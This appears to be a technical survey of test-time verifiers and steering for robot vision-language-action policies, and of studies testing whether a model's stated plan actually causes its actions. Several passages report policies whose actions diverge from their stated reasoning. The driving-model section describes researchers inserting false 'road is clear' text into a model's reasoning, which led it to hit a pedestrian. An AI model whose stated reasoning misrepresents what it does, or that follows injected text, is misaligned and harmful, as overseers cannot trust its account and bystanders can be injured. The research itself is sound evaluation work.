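RoboMonkey's Gaussian can add to this problem. If the policy proposes only the two detours, in equal numbers, the fitted Gaussian is centred between them. About 38% of the candidates drawn from it then fall within half a centimetre of straight ahead, where the policy proposed none. Flow matching was meant to avoid such averaged movements, and the verifier may not reject them.

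The experiments offer only indirect evidence on how much this matters. RoboMonkey's success in SIMPLER rose from 37.5% to 46.3% as Kwok and colleagues added more labelled pairs, which would be surprising if the labels were mostly misleading. With the same kind of label, VeriSpace reached 55%, but only 42% when Zhao and colleagues removed the depth information. On these tasks, the verifier's inputs seem to have limited it more than the labels did.

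However, these are simple pick-and-place tasks with few obstacles and usually one obvious route. Dai and colleagues list their method's reliance on closeness to the expert as a limitation. A direct test would train two otherwise identical verifiers, one on distance from the expert and the other on what happened after each action. None of the three papers reports such a test.

### Success and failure in earlier runs

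A verifier can avoid the assumption by learning from what happened when the policy ran. *DiVeR* uses runs that the policy itself produced, each marked as a success or a failure, and trains a small network to tell the two groups apart. If the data contain equal amounts of each, the ideal score for an action a in state s is

score = log [ρ⁺(s, a) / ρ⁻(s, a)]

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are how often that combination occurs in successful and failed runs. A combination three times as common in successes has a score of log 3, or about 1.1. One that is equally common in both scores zero.

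Every step gets the label of its whole run, so if the robot carries a mug perfectly for ten seconds and then drops it, all ten seconds count as failure. These labeling errors partly cancel out over many runs, but long stretches of routine movement still add little useful information.

DiVeR therefore gives more weight to moments when the choice of action is likely to matter. At each recorded state, it samples several candidate actions and measures how much the policy's internal features vary between them. It standardises this variation within each run to get ũ, then weights the step by exp(βũ). If β is 1, a step two standard deviations above the run's average has a weight of about 7.4, compared with about 0.37 for a step one standard deviation below. Weights tend to be high just before a grasp and low during movement through empty space.

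DiVeR improved on the policy alone by up to 13.6 points. It also beat a verifier built on a vision-language model by 4.6 points, and its verifier ran more than 700 times faster. DiVeR's verifier can be small because it uses the policy's internal features. A company that offers its model only through an online interface might not expose those features. In simulation, the researchers trained the verifier on 30 episodes of each task and tested it on 20 other episodes of the same tasks, so the gains don't show how it would handle a new task.

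Disagreement among candidates also does not reliably indicate danger. If the policy has never learned to avoid glasses, all its candidates may follow the same path into a glass. Because they vary little, DiVeR gives that moment a low weight. If the robot still puts the mug on the shelf, the run counts as a success and trains the verifier to favour the actions taken, including those that hit the glass.

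Hsieh and colleagues also trained their small verifier on the outcomes of runs. Both verifiers therefore learned from failed attempts, which distance labels from successful demonstrations cannot provide.

### Matching the movement to the instruction

The verifiers described so far mostly correct how a robot moves, but a robot can move well and still do the wrong thing. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to put a plastic container in a drawer but puts it in the oven, where it could melt or catch fire. The paper's verifier, CoVer, checks whether a movement fits the scene and the instruction.

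CoVer turns the image and instruction into one list of numbers and the action chunk, with the robot's recent movements, into another. Its score s is the similarity between the two lists. Training uses large batches of recorded examples and reduces, for each example i,

Lᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

where sᵢⱼ compares the scene and instruction of example i with the movement of example j. The loss falls when the matching movement scores higher than the other movements in the batch. A second version of the loss compares each movement with all the scenes. This is contrastive learning, and it needs no recorded failures because movements from other examples serve as the wrong answers.

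Those wrong answers are competent movements made for other scenes or instructions, so CoVer can learn that reaching for the oven doesn't match "put it in the drawer". It gets much less training in telling a careful reach for the drawer from a careless one. A path that knocks over a glass on the way to the shelf still matches the instruction to put the mug on the shelf.

CoVer also varies the instruction. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model rephrases the instruction in several ways based on the scene. In the experiments, the policy produced five action chunks for each of eight phrasings. CoVer scored all 40 against the user's original words, chose the phrasing with the highest average score and executed its highest-scoring chunk. Different wording can produce quite different movements, so rephrasing gives a more varied set of actions to choose from than repeated sampling does.

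The tests used instructions worded to confuse the policy. CoVer added 16 points to π0's 41.5% success rate on four familiar tasks in SIMPLER, and 31 points to its 29.7% success rate on three tasks with unfamiliar objects. Fine-tuning π0 on rephrased instructions, without a verifier, raised success on the familiar tasks by only 2.5 points. Choosing one rephrasing at random made almost no difference on average, and success on one task was only 1%. The verifier therefore seems to account for most of the benefit, although a robot that receives plain instructions has less to gain.

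Average success with the stronger π0.5 rose from 3.8% to 13.1% on a different set of simulated tasks. Most of the gain came from one task, where success rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. Success at stacking blocks rose from 0% to 0.7%.

CoVer takes only about 8 milliseconds, because it can process the image and instruction while the policy is running. Generating the candidates takes much longer. π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to generate a single action, while generating and scoring 16 candidates took 453 milliseconds and 32 candidates took 873 milliseconds. The 40 candidates used in the experiments would take longer on the same computer.

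### A path drawn on the image

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, by Zhang and Shah, introduces VERITAS, which scores candidate action chunks without training a verifier. A vision-language model receives the first camera image and the instruction. A detection model locates the relevant object, and the vision-language model then draws the path the gripper should follow as a series of points on the image. For each candidate chunk, a program calculates where the gripper would appear in the image. The score is the negative distance from that movement to the nearest part of the drawn path.

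The vision-language model runs only at the start, so scoring takes less than a millisecond. It could draw the path around the glass, which would bring some knowledge of harm into the score without any labels. But the path is two-dimensional, so a movement over the glass and one that hits it can cover the same pixels if the camera looks along the line between them. The path also stays fixed, so it becomes wrong if someone moves the glass during the task.

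In simulation, VERITAS raised π0's success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points. On real robots, with π0 and π0.5 and 50 trials per task, success rates on four tasks rose from 34–44% to 56–60%, a gain of about 21 points, although the paper's text gives 35%. The real-robot results were also more favourable to V-GPS than those from other groups' tests. A V-GPS critic trained on recordings from the same type of robot beat the policy alone on all four tasks, by nine or ten points on average, though VERITAS did better on each.

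VERITAS also turns its successful runs into training data. Zhang and Shah fine-tuned π0 on 656 successful simulated runs, which raised its average success rate without a verifier by 9.7 percentage points. On real robots, they found similar results from fine-tuning on between 20 and 100 successful runs and on the same number of human demonstrations. Each comparison used only 20 trials per policy, so their example of 70% against 65% differs by one trial.

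Fine-tuning on the runs the filter keeps can make unsafe behavior permanent, because the filter keeps runs that finish the task even if they cause harm. If some of those runs knocked over a glass, the policy learns to repeat the movement. A verifier that ignores harm affects one decision at a time when it only selects actions, but training on its choices affects every action the policy later proposes.

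### The policy's own confidence

The policy itself may also provide a useful score. *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MG-Select, a method for policies that generate an action as a sequence of tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. OpenVLA and π0-FAST work this way.

MG-Select runs the policy twice, once normally and once with the instruction, the joint readings or both hidden. It measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

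C = Σᵢ Σₓ Qᵢ(x) log [Qᵢ(x) / Pᵢ(x)]

Pᵢ(x) is the normal probability of token x at position i, and Qᵢ(x) is its probability with the information hidden. The robot executes the candidate with the highest C. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and each has a 50% probability with the information hidden. If their normal probabilities are 90% and 10%, that position contributes about 0.51 to C. If they are 60% and 40%, it contributes only 0.02. The probabilities at each position depend on the tokens before it, so different candidates get different totals.

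The score measures how strongly the hidden information changed which actions the policy favors. It contains no outside evidence that the action is right. A policy that has learned to take the short path past the glass may be most confident about that path.

On 24 simulated kitchen tasks with 100 demonstrations each, MG-Select raised π0-FAST's success rate from 40.2% to 43.7% without changing the policy. It reached 48.1% after Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy with some inputs hidden, which helps it produce sensible probabilities when those inputs are missing. Choosing the candidate that the fine-tuned policy rated most probable reached 46.8%, so MG-Select's more elaborate score added 1.3 points.

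More data also reduced the benefit. With 300 demonstrations per task, MG-Select raised the unchanged policy's success rate only from 61.2% to 61.3%. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, the policy succeeded in 17 of 32 trials alone and in 23 with MG-Select. This is encouraging, but there were too few trials to be conclusive. The added delay is small because the candidates can share the processing of the image and instruction.

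### The same tasks and the same number of candidates

Each method's designers reported most of these gains, using different policies, tasks and settings. Zhao and colleagues also ran three of these methods in the tests that showed no benefit from V-GPS, under the same conditions and with 200 trials for each combination.

| Method | Success with OpenVLA | Success with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 37.0% | 57.0% |
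| V-GPS | 36.0% | 53.5% |
| RoboMonkey | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| MG-Select | 39.0% | 57.5% |
| VeriSpace | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Only VeriSpace's gain with OpenVLA is clearly larger than chance would explain, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 28 points. RoboMonkey's gain of 3.5 points is much smaller than the nine its designers reported, but there are too few trials to rule out a true gain of nine. With the stronger π0-FAST, chance could explain every difference in the table.

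The researchers who designed VeriSpace report that it raised π0-FAST from 88.1% to 94.2% on LIBERO, but Jang and colleagues had measured the same policy at 92.0% without a verifier. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from a weaker baseline.

Adding more candidates soon stops helping. VeriSpace's success rate with OpenVLA rose from 55% with eight candidates to 56% with 32. Zhang and Shah found little improvement beyond eight, and MG-Select did about as well with four as with 64. The candidates may be too similar, or the judges may be unable to identify the best ones. More candidates can even worsen results if the judge's errors favour bad actions.

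### How guidance changes an action

Guidance changes a candidate while a flow or diffusion head is still turning noise into a chunk. If x is the unfinished chunk at time τ, and v is the direction that a flow head outputs, one step of size δ is

x_new = x + δ × v(x, s, τ)

A policy that generates a chunk in four steps uses δ = 0.25. The direction also gives an estimate of the finished chunk at any point along the way:

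x̂ = x + (1 − τ) × v(x, s, τ)

A value function can score this estimate. If it is a neural network, the computer can also work out its gradient, written ∇Q, which gives how much the score would rise with a small change in each number of the chunk. Guidance adds that gradient to the policy's direction:

x_new = x + δ × [v(x, s, τ) + λ∇Q(s, x̂)]

The weight λ controls how strongly the value function pushes. With λ = 0, the policy generates its usual chunk.

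A diffusion head takes a similar step. Its network estimates a slightly cleaner chunk, μ, and the computer usually adds a little fresh noise, σz. With guidance, the step becomes x_new = μ + λσ²∇Q + σz.

Suppose one number in the chunk is the height at which the mug passes a 9-centimetre-tall glass. Halfway through generation, at τ = 0.5, x is 4 centimetres and v is 8. The estimated final height is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 centimetres, so the mug would hit the glass. Without guidance, two more steps of 0.25 take the height to 6 and then to 8 centimetres, if v stays the same.

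Suppose we add a value function that prefers more clearance, with a gradient of 1 and a weight of 4. The next step gives 4 + 0.25 × (8 + 4) = 7 centimetres and the one after that gives 10, so the mug clears the glass. In practice, the policy recalculates v at each step and may pull the path back down, so the result depends on the balance between the policy and the value function.

This works only if the value function accounts for the glass. V-GPS's critic gives a higher score to whichever path finishes sooner, so its gradient would push the mug down towards the short path. Guidance increases a task score's influence on the action, and it would do the same for a safety score.

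Value-Guided Denoising, FM-Steer and Guided Action Flow steer a policy during generation. Vision-Language Steering does so with a reward that a vision-language model writes. For the mug, this reward could be −Σ max(0, 5 − dₜ)², where dₜ is the distance in centimetres between the mug and the glass at step t. The reward is zero when the mug stays at least 5 centimetres from the glass. If the mug comes closer, the reward's gradient pushes it away from the glass.

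A written reward can cover a hazard that never appeared in a critic's training data, but it still depends on the model detecting the glass and the robot measuring its position correctly. If the model writes a reward only for reaching the shelf, the gradient again does not account for spills.

### Why guidance reaches further and carries more risk

If a movement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, a method that selects from ten candidates can choose it only about 1% of the time. Guidance can push the sample towards that movement from almost any starting noise. Guidance can also combine changes that rarely occur together, such as lifting the mug higher and turning the wrist to keep it level.

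In theory, the two approaches have the same goal. If p(a) is the policy's probability of producing chunk a, both can aim to choose chunks with probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The softmax rule in V-GPS approaches this distribution as the number of candidates grows. Exact guidance would reach it without needing many candidates, and would never produce a chunk to which the policy assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

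In practice, guidance is approximate. Early in generation, x̂ is roughly an average of the chunks that could still result, so it may run into an obstacle that the policy would pass on either side. The value function then scores a movement that neither the demonstrators nor the policy would make, and its gradient there may point in any direction.

The push can also take the unfinished chunk outside the mixtures of noise and demonstrations the policy was trained on. The policy's own direction v then becomes unreliable, and it may fail to bring the movement back to something realistic.

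Errors in the value function make this worse. Suppose a critic wrongly scores a violent wrist twist highly. Selection executes the twist only if the policy proposes it, whereas guidance can turn an ordinary movement into the twist by following the gradient. A small λ limits this drift but also limits how much guidance can correct.

Guidance also requires deeper access to the policy because it intervenes at every step inside the action head. An online interface that returns only finished actions isn't enough. Guidance doesn't apply directly to OpenVLA or π0-FAST, which choose from a fixed set of tokens and so have no continuous action chunk to adjust.

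### Looking several chunks ahead

Both approaches usually judge one chunk at a time. A grasp can look good now and still make it impossible to fit the mug on the shelf later. Tree search addresses this by predicting the result of each candidate, generating new candidates from that result, and repeating.

This requires a simulator or a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. With five candidates per step, a search three chunks deep covers 125 sequences and needs 155 predictions to examine them all. Search programs therefore spend most of their effort on promising branches. A common rule explores the action with the highest

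Q̄(s, a) + c × p(a) × √n(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

Q̄ is the average value found so far after that action, p(a) is the policy's preference for it, and n counts earlier visits to the state or to the action from that state. The second part favours actions with high p(a) that the search has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of this part.

V-VLAPS adds a value function to this kind of search to estimate how good a predicted state is, so the search doesn't have to simulate every sequence to the end. The search can find problems that scoring a single chunk would miss, but only if the predictions are right. If the world model wrongly predicts that the glass stays standing after the mug hits it, looking further ahead won't reveal the problem.

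The table compares how the methods learn and what they need. Times come from different computers, so they show only rough scale.

| Method | Training signal | Access to the policy | Added delay | Failures or harm in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | Distance to the demonstrated action | Sampled actions | About 650 ms in total for 16 candidates | Neither |
| RoVer | Distance and direction to the demonstrated action | Sampled actions | 93 ms per step for 10 candidates | Neither |
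| VeriSpace | Distance to the demonstrated action, plus generated reasoning | Sampled actions | Grows with the number of candidates | Neither |
| *DiVeR* | Success or failure of whole runs | Sampled chunks and internal features | Very small for scoring, plus sampling | Task failures |
| Hsieh and colleagues' verifier | Outcomes of runs | Internal image features | 37 ms at the median | Task failures |
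| CoVer | Recorded matches of scene, instruction and movement | Sampled chunks for several phrasings | 8 ms for scoring, about 390 ms more for 16 candidates | Neither |
| VERITAS | None for the verifier | Sampled chunks | Under 1 ms for scoring, plus sampling and a path drawn at the start | No labels |
| MG-Select | None, or fine-tuning with hidden inputs | Token probabilities | Small when candidates share processing | No labels |
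| Gradient guidance | A value function or a written reward | Every generation step | A gradient calculation at each guided step | Depends on the value function or reward |
| Value-guided tree search | A value function | Sampled actions, plus a simulator or world model | Grows with the number of predictions | Depends on the value function |

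## How is a robot's action checked against its own stated plan?

The judges described so far compare a movement with a demonstration, earlier runs or the user's instruction. A reasoning VLA's text plan gives them something more specific to compare it with. Asked to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket, the policy might list four steps and give "pick up the soup" as the next one. If its gripper is about to close on a box of cream cheese, a program that compares the movement with the plan can catch the mistake without rewards or demonstrations.

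*Do What You Say* introduces SEAL, which checks a robot's actions against its stated plan. Before the robot moves, SEAL predicts where several candidate movements would lead and picks one whose outcome matches the plan. In simulation, this raised success, often by a lot. But a robot can carry out its plan exactly and still knock over a glass. In some policies, the plan also has little influence on the movement that follows it.

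### Why a correct plan can lead to the wrong movement

SEAL's reasoning VLA is a version of π0 fine-tuned on annotated recordings of demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Pro used videos of the demonstrations to divide each task into subtasks and mark when each one ended, and the results were checked by hand. The fine-tuned policy generates a plan, produces one action chunk after another for the current subtask, and then outputs a marker that switches it back to text so that it can update the plan.

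Training reduces the sum of two equally weighted losses. One measures how well the model predicts the text, and the other measures how well it reproduces the recorded movement, given that text. Neither measures whether the movement achieves what the text describes. On familiar tasks, after training on the smallest of three datasets, the policy's plans were correct every time, and the failures came mostly from the movements.

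*Do What You Say* calls this mismatch the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. A chain of thought is text that a model generates on the way to an answer. In research on language models, it is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. The paper instead calls it faithful if the physical outcome matches the text, and a robot's chain of thought can be faithful in one sense but not the other.

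### SEAL's objective and its three stages

SEAL aims to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E[R(o, ℓ)]

ℓ is the current plan, and o is everything the robot will observe until the end of the subtask. R measures whether those observations fulfil the plan. E is the average over randomness in the policy's actions and in how the world responds. If R is 1 for a fulfilled plan and 0 otherwise, a policy that fulfils its plan seven times out of ten has a loss of −0.7.

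Training can't easily reduce this loss, because nobody can compute its gradient through real contacts between objects, and nobody has a formula for R that covers every plan. SEAL therefore uses three stages to sample candidates and select one.

The first stage, *hypothesize*, draws ten candidates of different lengths from the policy. Each covers the whole subtask, so it consists of many chunks. V-GPS, by contrast, scores one short chunk at a time and can favour different objects from one moment to the next.

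The second stage, *predict*, alternates with the first. The policy needs a new image after every few actions, so a simulator executes those actions in a separate copy of the scene and returns the image that would result. The policy then proposes its next actions, and the two stages repeat until the policy outputs the marker that ends the subtask.

The third stage, *verify*, uses GPT-4o without extra training. It receives an image of the scene at the start of the episode, two images of the predicted final state (one from a fixed camera and one from the wrist) and the subtask text. It is prompted to find the target object, then check whether the gripper holds it or whether it has reached the right place. It returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

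SEAL sends each candidate to GPT-4o as soon as it is complete, and the robot executes the first one that GPT-4o accepts, without waiting for all ten verdicts. This saves time but tends to favour short movements. In the example of the mug and the glass, the 20-step path that hits the glass is complete before the 30-step path that clears it. If the short path still puts the mug on the shelf, GPT-4o is likely to accept it before receiving the longer one.

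### The LIBERO tests

The researchers tested four systems on LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks: π0 without plans, π0 steered by V-GPS, the reasoning policy alone, and the reasoning policy with SEAL. V-GPS and SEAL each chose from ten candidates. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task, after training on LIBERO-100, the largest dataset.

| Test | π0 | π0 with V-GPS | Reasoning policy | SEAL |
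|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| Rephrased instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Replaced or added objects in the scene | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| Changed viewpoint and background | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |

The new combinations are the hardest test of instruction following. A policy that has learned to put A and B in a basket, and separately to put C in it, has to put in A and C. Generating a plan accounts for 22 points of the improvement over π0, and SEAL's check adds another 15. SEAL beat the reasoning policy on 12 of the 13 tasks, so the gain doesn't come from a single task. On familiar tasks, SEAL's lead over the reasoning policy is about six points, somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the reasoning policy's results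 on the ten individual tasks average 91%.

With the smallest dataset, SEAL didn't help on new combinations, succeeding in 16% of trials, compared with 18% for the reasoning policy alone, 17% for V-GPS and 14% for π0. With the middle dataset, it succeeded in 26%, compared with 23% for the reasoning policy alone. These averages cover different sets of tasks, but two combinations were tested with all three dataset sizes. On those two, SEAL succeeded in 16% of trials with the smallest dataset, 7% with the middle one and 71% with the largest, compared with 18%, 3% and 36% for the reasoning policy alone. With the two smaller datasets, the policy probably produced few good movements for SEAL to choose from.

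When the viewpoint changed, SEAL did much better than the other systems but still failed in more than half of the trials. On one task, putting a black bowl in a drawer and closing it, π0, which generates no plan, succeeded 72% of the time. The reasoning policy succeeded only 2% of the time on its own and 32% with SEAL.

### Why V-GPS misjudged new instructions

On familiar tasks, V-GPS's scores rose steadily as the robot got closer to finishing. On new combinations, they were too high and indicated progress where there was none. The researchers suspect the cause is the small language model that encodes the instruction for the critic, which had been trained only on the instructions in the dataset.

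Suppose every recording that mentions the soup also has the robot put tomato sauce in the basket, and the new instruction is to put in the soup and the butter. If the critic treats this like the instruction from the recordings, an arm carrying the sauce, ten steps from releasing it, scores about −9.15 under the original V-GPS rewards. The true value is far lower, because the robot is finishing the wrong task. Every candidate that continues towards the basket gets a high score, so ranking them doesn't correct the error.

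The researchers trained this critic with IQL, whereas most of the original V-GPS results used Cal-QL. Cal-QL might have done better because it lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions. But it applies this penalty to unfamiliar actions under instructions from the recordings, so it might not fix errors caused by an unfamiliar instruction.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that V-GPS steered π0, while SEAL steered the reasoning policy, so the two systems differ in both the policy and how they judge actions. Comparing SEAL with the reasoning policy alone keeps the policy the same, so it is better evidence that checking against the plan helps.

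### Exact predictions and long waits

SEAL's predictions were exact because they all came from copies of the simulator used for the test. After GPT-4o accepted a candidate, the program set every copy to that candidate's final state and continued from there, so the chosen movement never had to work a second time.

In effect, the policy could try each subtask ten times and keep an attempt that worked. If it completes a subtask half the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. A real robot that drops a mug can't return to the moment before the grasp. The researchers acknowledge that it would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the room to test its attempts in advance, and either would make mistakes.

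The reported speed also needs careful interpretation because it averages long waits over many steps. With ten candidates, SEAL took an average of 347 milliseconds per step, including 163 for GPT-4o. But each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, running in the background while the policy generated other candidates. Over a 60-step movement, a 10-second wait averages only about 167 milliseconds per step.

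A robot would still have to wait for the query to finish before starting the subtask, because SEAL executes only what GPT-4o has accepted. The simulated scene doesn't change during the wait, but in a real kitchen somebody could put a glass in the way.

### Predicting outcomes for a real arm

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, had already replaced the simulator with a learned world model in a method called FOREWARN. They tested it on a real Franka arm controlled by Diffusion Policy, which they trained on 100 demonstrations per task. This policy generates no plan, so FOREWARN compares outcomes with the user's description of the task.

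FOREWARN samples 100 movements, each with 64 steps that take about four seconds in total to execute, and reduces them to six that clearly differ. The world model predicts each movement's outcome as a series of latent states, which are compressed lists of numbers. It learned from 300 recordings per task, including failed runs, so that it could predict bad outcomes as well as good ones. A version of the vision-language model Llama 3.2, fine-tuned to interpret the latent states, then describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". The vision-language model then receives the task with all six descriptions and picks one.

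With FOREWARN, success rates rose from the policy's 30% alone to 80% at serving a cup of water, from 20% to 70% at picking up a bag of chips without crushing them, and from 10% to 70% at moving a fork to a bowl. The paper reports 20 trials per rate, but every rate is a multiple of 10% and the error margins correspond to ten trials, so the samples may be smaller. The gains are large enough that a smaller sample hardly affects the overall conclusion.

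Wu and colleagues then changed the task descriptions. In one case, they added that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot should hold the rim. FOREWARN still succeeded in 60–80% of trials, while a classifier trained to predict success from the same latent states fell from 70–80% to 0–20%. The classifier doesn't receive the description, so it couldn't adapt.

A user could warn FOREWARN in the same way about a full glass next to the shelf, but the warning would help only if the predicted outcome showed the collision.

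The paper also measured how often the descriptions were right. On the cup and the bag, FOREWARN's model described 82% of outcomes correctly, compared with 85% when it had the actual future, so using the world model's predictions lowered accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, was right only 52% of the time even with real images of what happened. SEAL asks GPT-4o an easier, yes-or-no question, so the 52% figure doesn't directly apply to SEAL. But SEAL's designers report that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object, especially when something blocks the view.

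FOREWARN needs 3.7 seconds for each decision, including 2.3 seconds to choose among the descriptions. A robot that stopped to decide before every four-second movement would spend almost half its time waiting.

Later methods vary this design. Like SEAL, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) alternates between sampling actions and predicting their results, but it uses a learned world model. It alternates because the outcomes of very short movements often look the same to the judge. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) converts the predictions into images and scores them against the instruction. It also adds predefined hand movements to the candidates, so the robot isn't limited to what the policy proposes.

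Tests on a real robot in *Verify2Act* (2026) show that the check depends heavily on the world model. A vision-language model proposes a plan, a world model predicts the result and a critic decides whether the result meets the goal. With the system's own world model, the critic approved every plan that the robot executed. When the researchers substituted another world model, the critic did not approve 38% of plans within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot executed them anyway. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for approved plans, so approval was a poor predictor of success. The vision-language model alone proposed a correct plan in 93% of episodes, which left few planning mistakes to catch.

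### What a match between plan and outcome can mean

Suppose the robot's plan is "put the mug on the shelf", and SEAL accepts a movement that does this. We would still need separate tests for whether the robot meant to do it, whether it understood the task and whether the movement is harmless.

| Claim | How to test it | How it can be false for the mug and the glass |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome matches the plan | Compare the final scene with the text | The mug lands beside the shelf |
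| The plan caused the movement | Edit the plan and see whether the movement changes accordingly | With the plan changed to "put the mug in the sink", the arm still goes to the shelf |
| The plan is right | Compare the plan with the instruction and the scene | The plan is to move a bowl, but the user asked for the mug |
| The plan is safe | Work out what following it would do to everything nearby | The plan is to move the mug straight to the shelf, through the glass |

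SEAL tests only whether the outcome matches the plan. If moving the bowl is the wrong plan, SEAL still looks for a movement that moves it, and a better verifier makes the robot carry out the wrong plan more reliably.

The policy's plans are also unlikely to mention the glass. When the researchers had Gemini annotate the demonstrations, they told it to write the steps from the task goal alone, without examining the video, and the policy learned to produce similar plans. GPT-4o's prompt covers only the target object and where it should end up, so GPT-4o isn't asked about a glass lying on its side, even though the final image may well show one. If the arm hit somebody's hand on the way, the images of the start and the end might not show it.

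A more detailed plan would help. If the plan were "lift the mug over the glass and put it on the shelf", a spill would count as a mismatch, and the check could protect the glass if GPT-4o detected the spill.

### Editing a robot's plan

Several groups have tested whether a plan causes the robot's movement by changing or removing the plan's text. Two of them used DeepThinkVLA, a policy that generates a new plan before every chunk of ten actions. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the policy, argues that imitating annotated plans can't guarantee that the text influences the actions. The policy's training therefore includes reinforcement learning intended to strengthen that link.

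In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the names of objects in the instruction, the plan or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the image which task it should do. They ran 600 episodes under each condition and counted how often the robot completed the original task.

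| Instruction | Plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names changed | 76.5% |
| Object names changed | Generated from the changed instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names changed | Taken from the policy's response to the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two conditions give the most direct evidence that the policy uses its plan. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, and replacing its plan with a correct one raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 32 to 64), with gains on all ten tasks. If the policy had ignored the plan, success would have stayed at about 11.5%.

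Trinh and colleagues predicted before the run that a correct plan would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. Success remained 38 points below normal, so the instruction probably influences the movement directly as well. Conflicting texts may also confuse the policy. Inserting a plan from outside slightly changed the format of the policy's input, but the researchers checked that change on only one action and didn't measure its effect on success.

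Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found much weaker effects in the same policy. They first improved its plans with a method called TRUST. While the policy is generating text, a separate value model estimates how likely the finished text is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, TRUST raises the probabilities of the next words that the value model scores highest. With TRUST, 90% of the policy's statements about whether the gripper was holding something were correct, up from 69%. But over 1,509 simulated episodes, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The changed plans turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

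They also found that after the policy stated that it would grasp or release an object, the gripper moved in the stated direction 9% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 15% of the time, and hardly moved the other 76%. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a gripper that is still approaching an object does not need to close yet. Movement in the opposite direction is less likely to be harmless. When the policy stated that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

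In another test on 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues replaced or removed the plan. Success was 86% with the original plans, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Chance could explain all these differences. Editing the text did affect the movement, changing the gripper command in 19 to 27% of the edited chunks, but the changes had no clear relation to the meaning of the edits.

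Different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names caused a loss of about 20 points on LIBERO-Goal, but only 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene gives more clues about what to do. Karnik and colleagues ran 100 episodes, too few to rule out a loss of about five points. The policy may use the plan mainly to choose an object and rely on the camera images to time the grasp.

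Other policies behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the plan and the instruction described different tasks. The robot did the planned task in 94% of trials and never did the instructed one. They also cite an experiment in which people corrected another policy's plans, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

Removing the text is a less reliable test than editing it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) notes that removal may alter a model's computation in several ways, so the result doesn't directly show where the decision came from. The paper found that the text has a strong causal influence on the action when a policy generates the text first and bases its action on it, but that generating text first can make stronger VLAs worse. A partial explanation, from *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot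 Manipulation* (2026), is that text helps only if the training annotations are reliable and relevant to the action.

### Agreement and causation in driving models

Self-driving researchers have studied the same problem because several driving models generate an explanation before choosing a path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and causation in a driving simulator, and the two measures gave opposite rankings.

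ORION's text and commands agreed more often than those of the other models. When its text called for braking or speeding up, its commands did the same 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. At every step of a drive along an empty road, the researchers then inserted a text that had accompanied braking. The distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. It fell by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the text with repetitions of the word "depicts". The text affected the driving, but not through its meaning. ORION's text and commands probably agree because both respond to the same camera images.

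Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower on agreement, partly because it kept generating text that told the car to slow down even when the car had almost stopped. But its driving did follow the meaning of the text. When the inserted text described a stopped car on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. Text about a pedestrian cut the distance by 15 metres.

This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it generated its own text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the vehicle stopped every time, apparently because the obstacle was too obvious for the text to override.

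Alpamayo learned from real video, and the simulator's images look different. This mismatch probably weakened its vision and made it depend more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as an upper limit. The crash rates are also very rough estimates, with only four trials per condition.

Karnik and colleagues found that correcting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed how it drove in a simulator built from real driving data. In one scene, the model's text called for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green, but the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. With the corrected text, the car slowed down.

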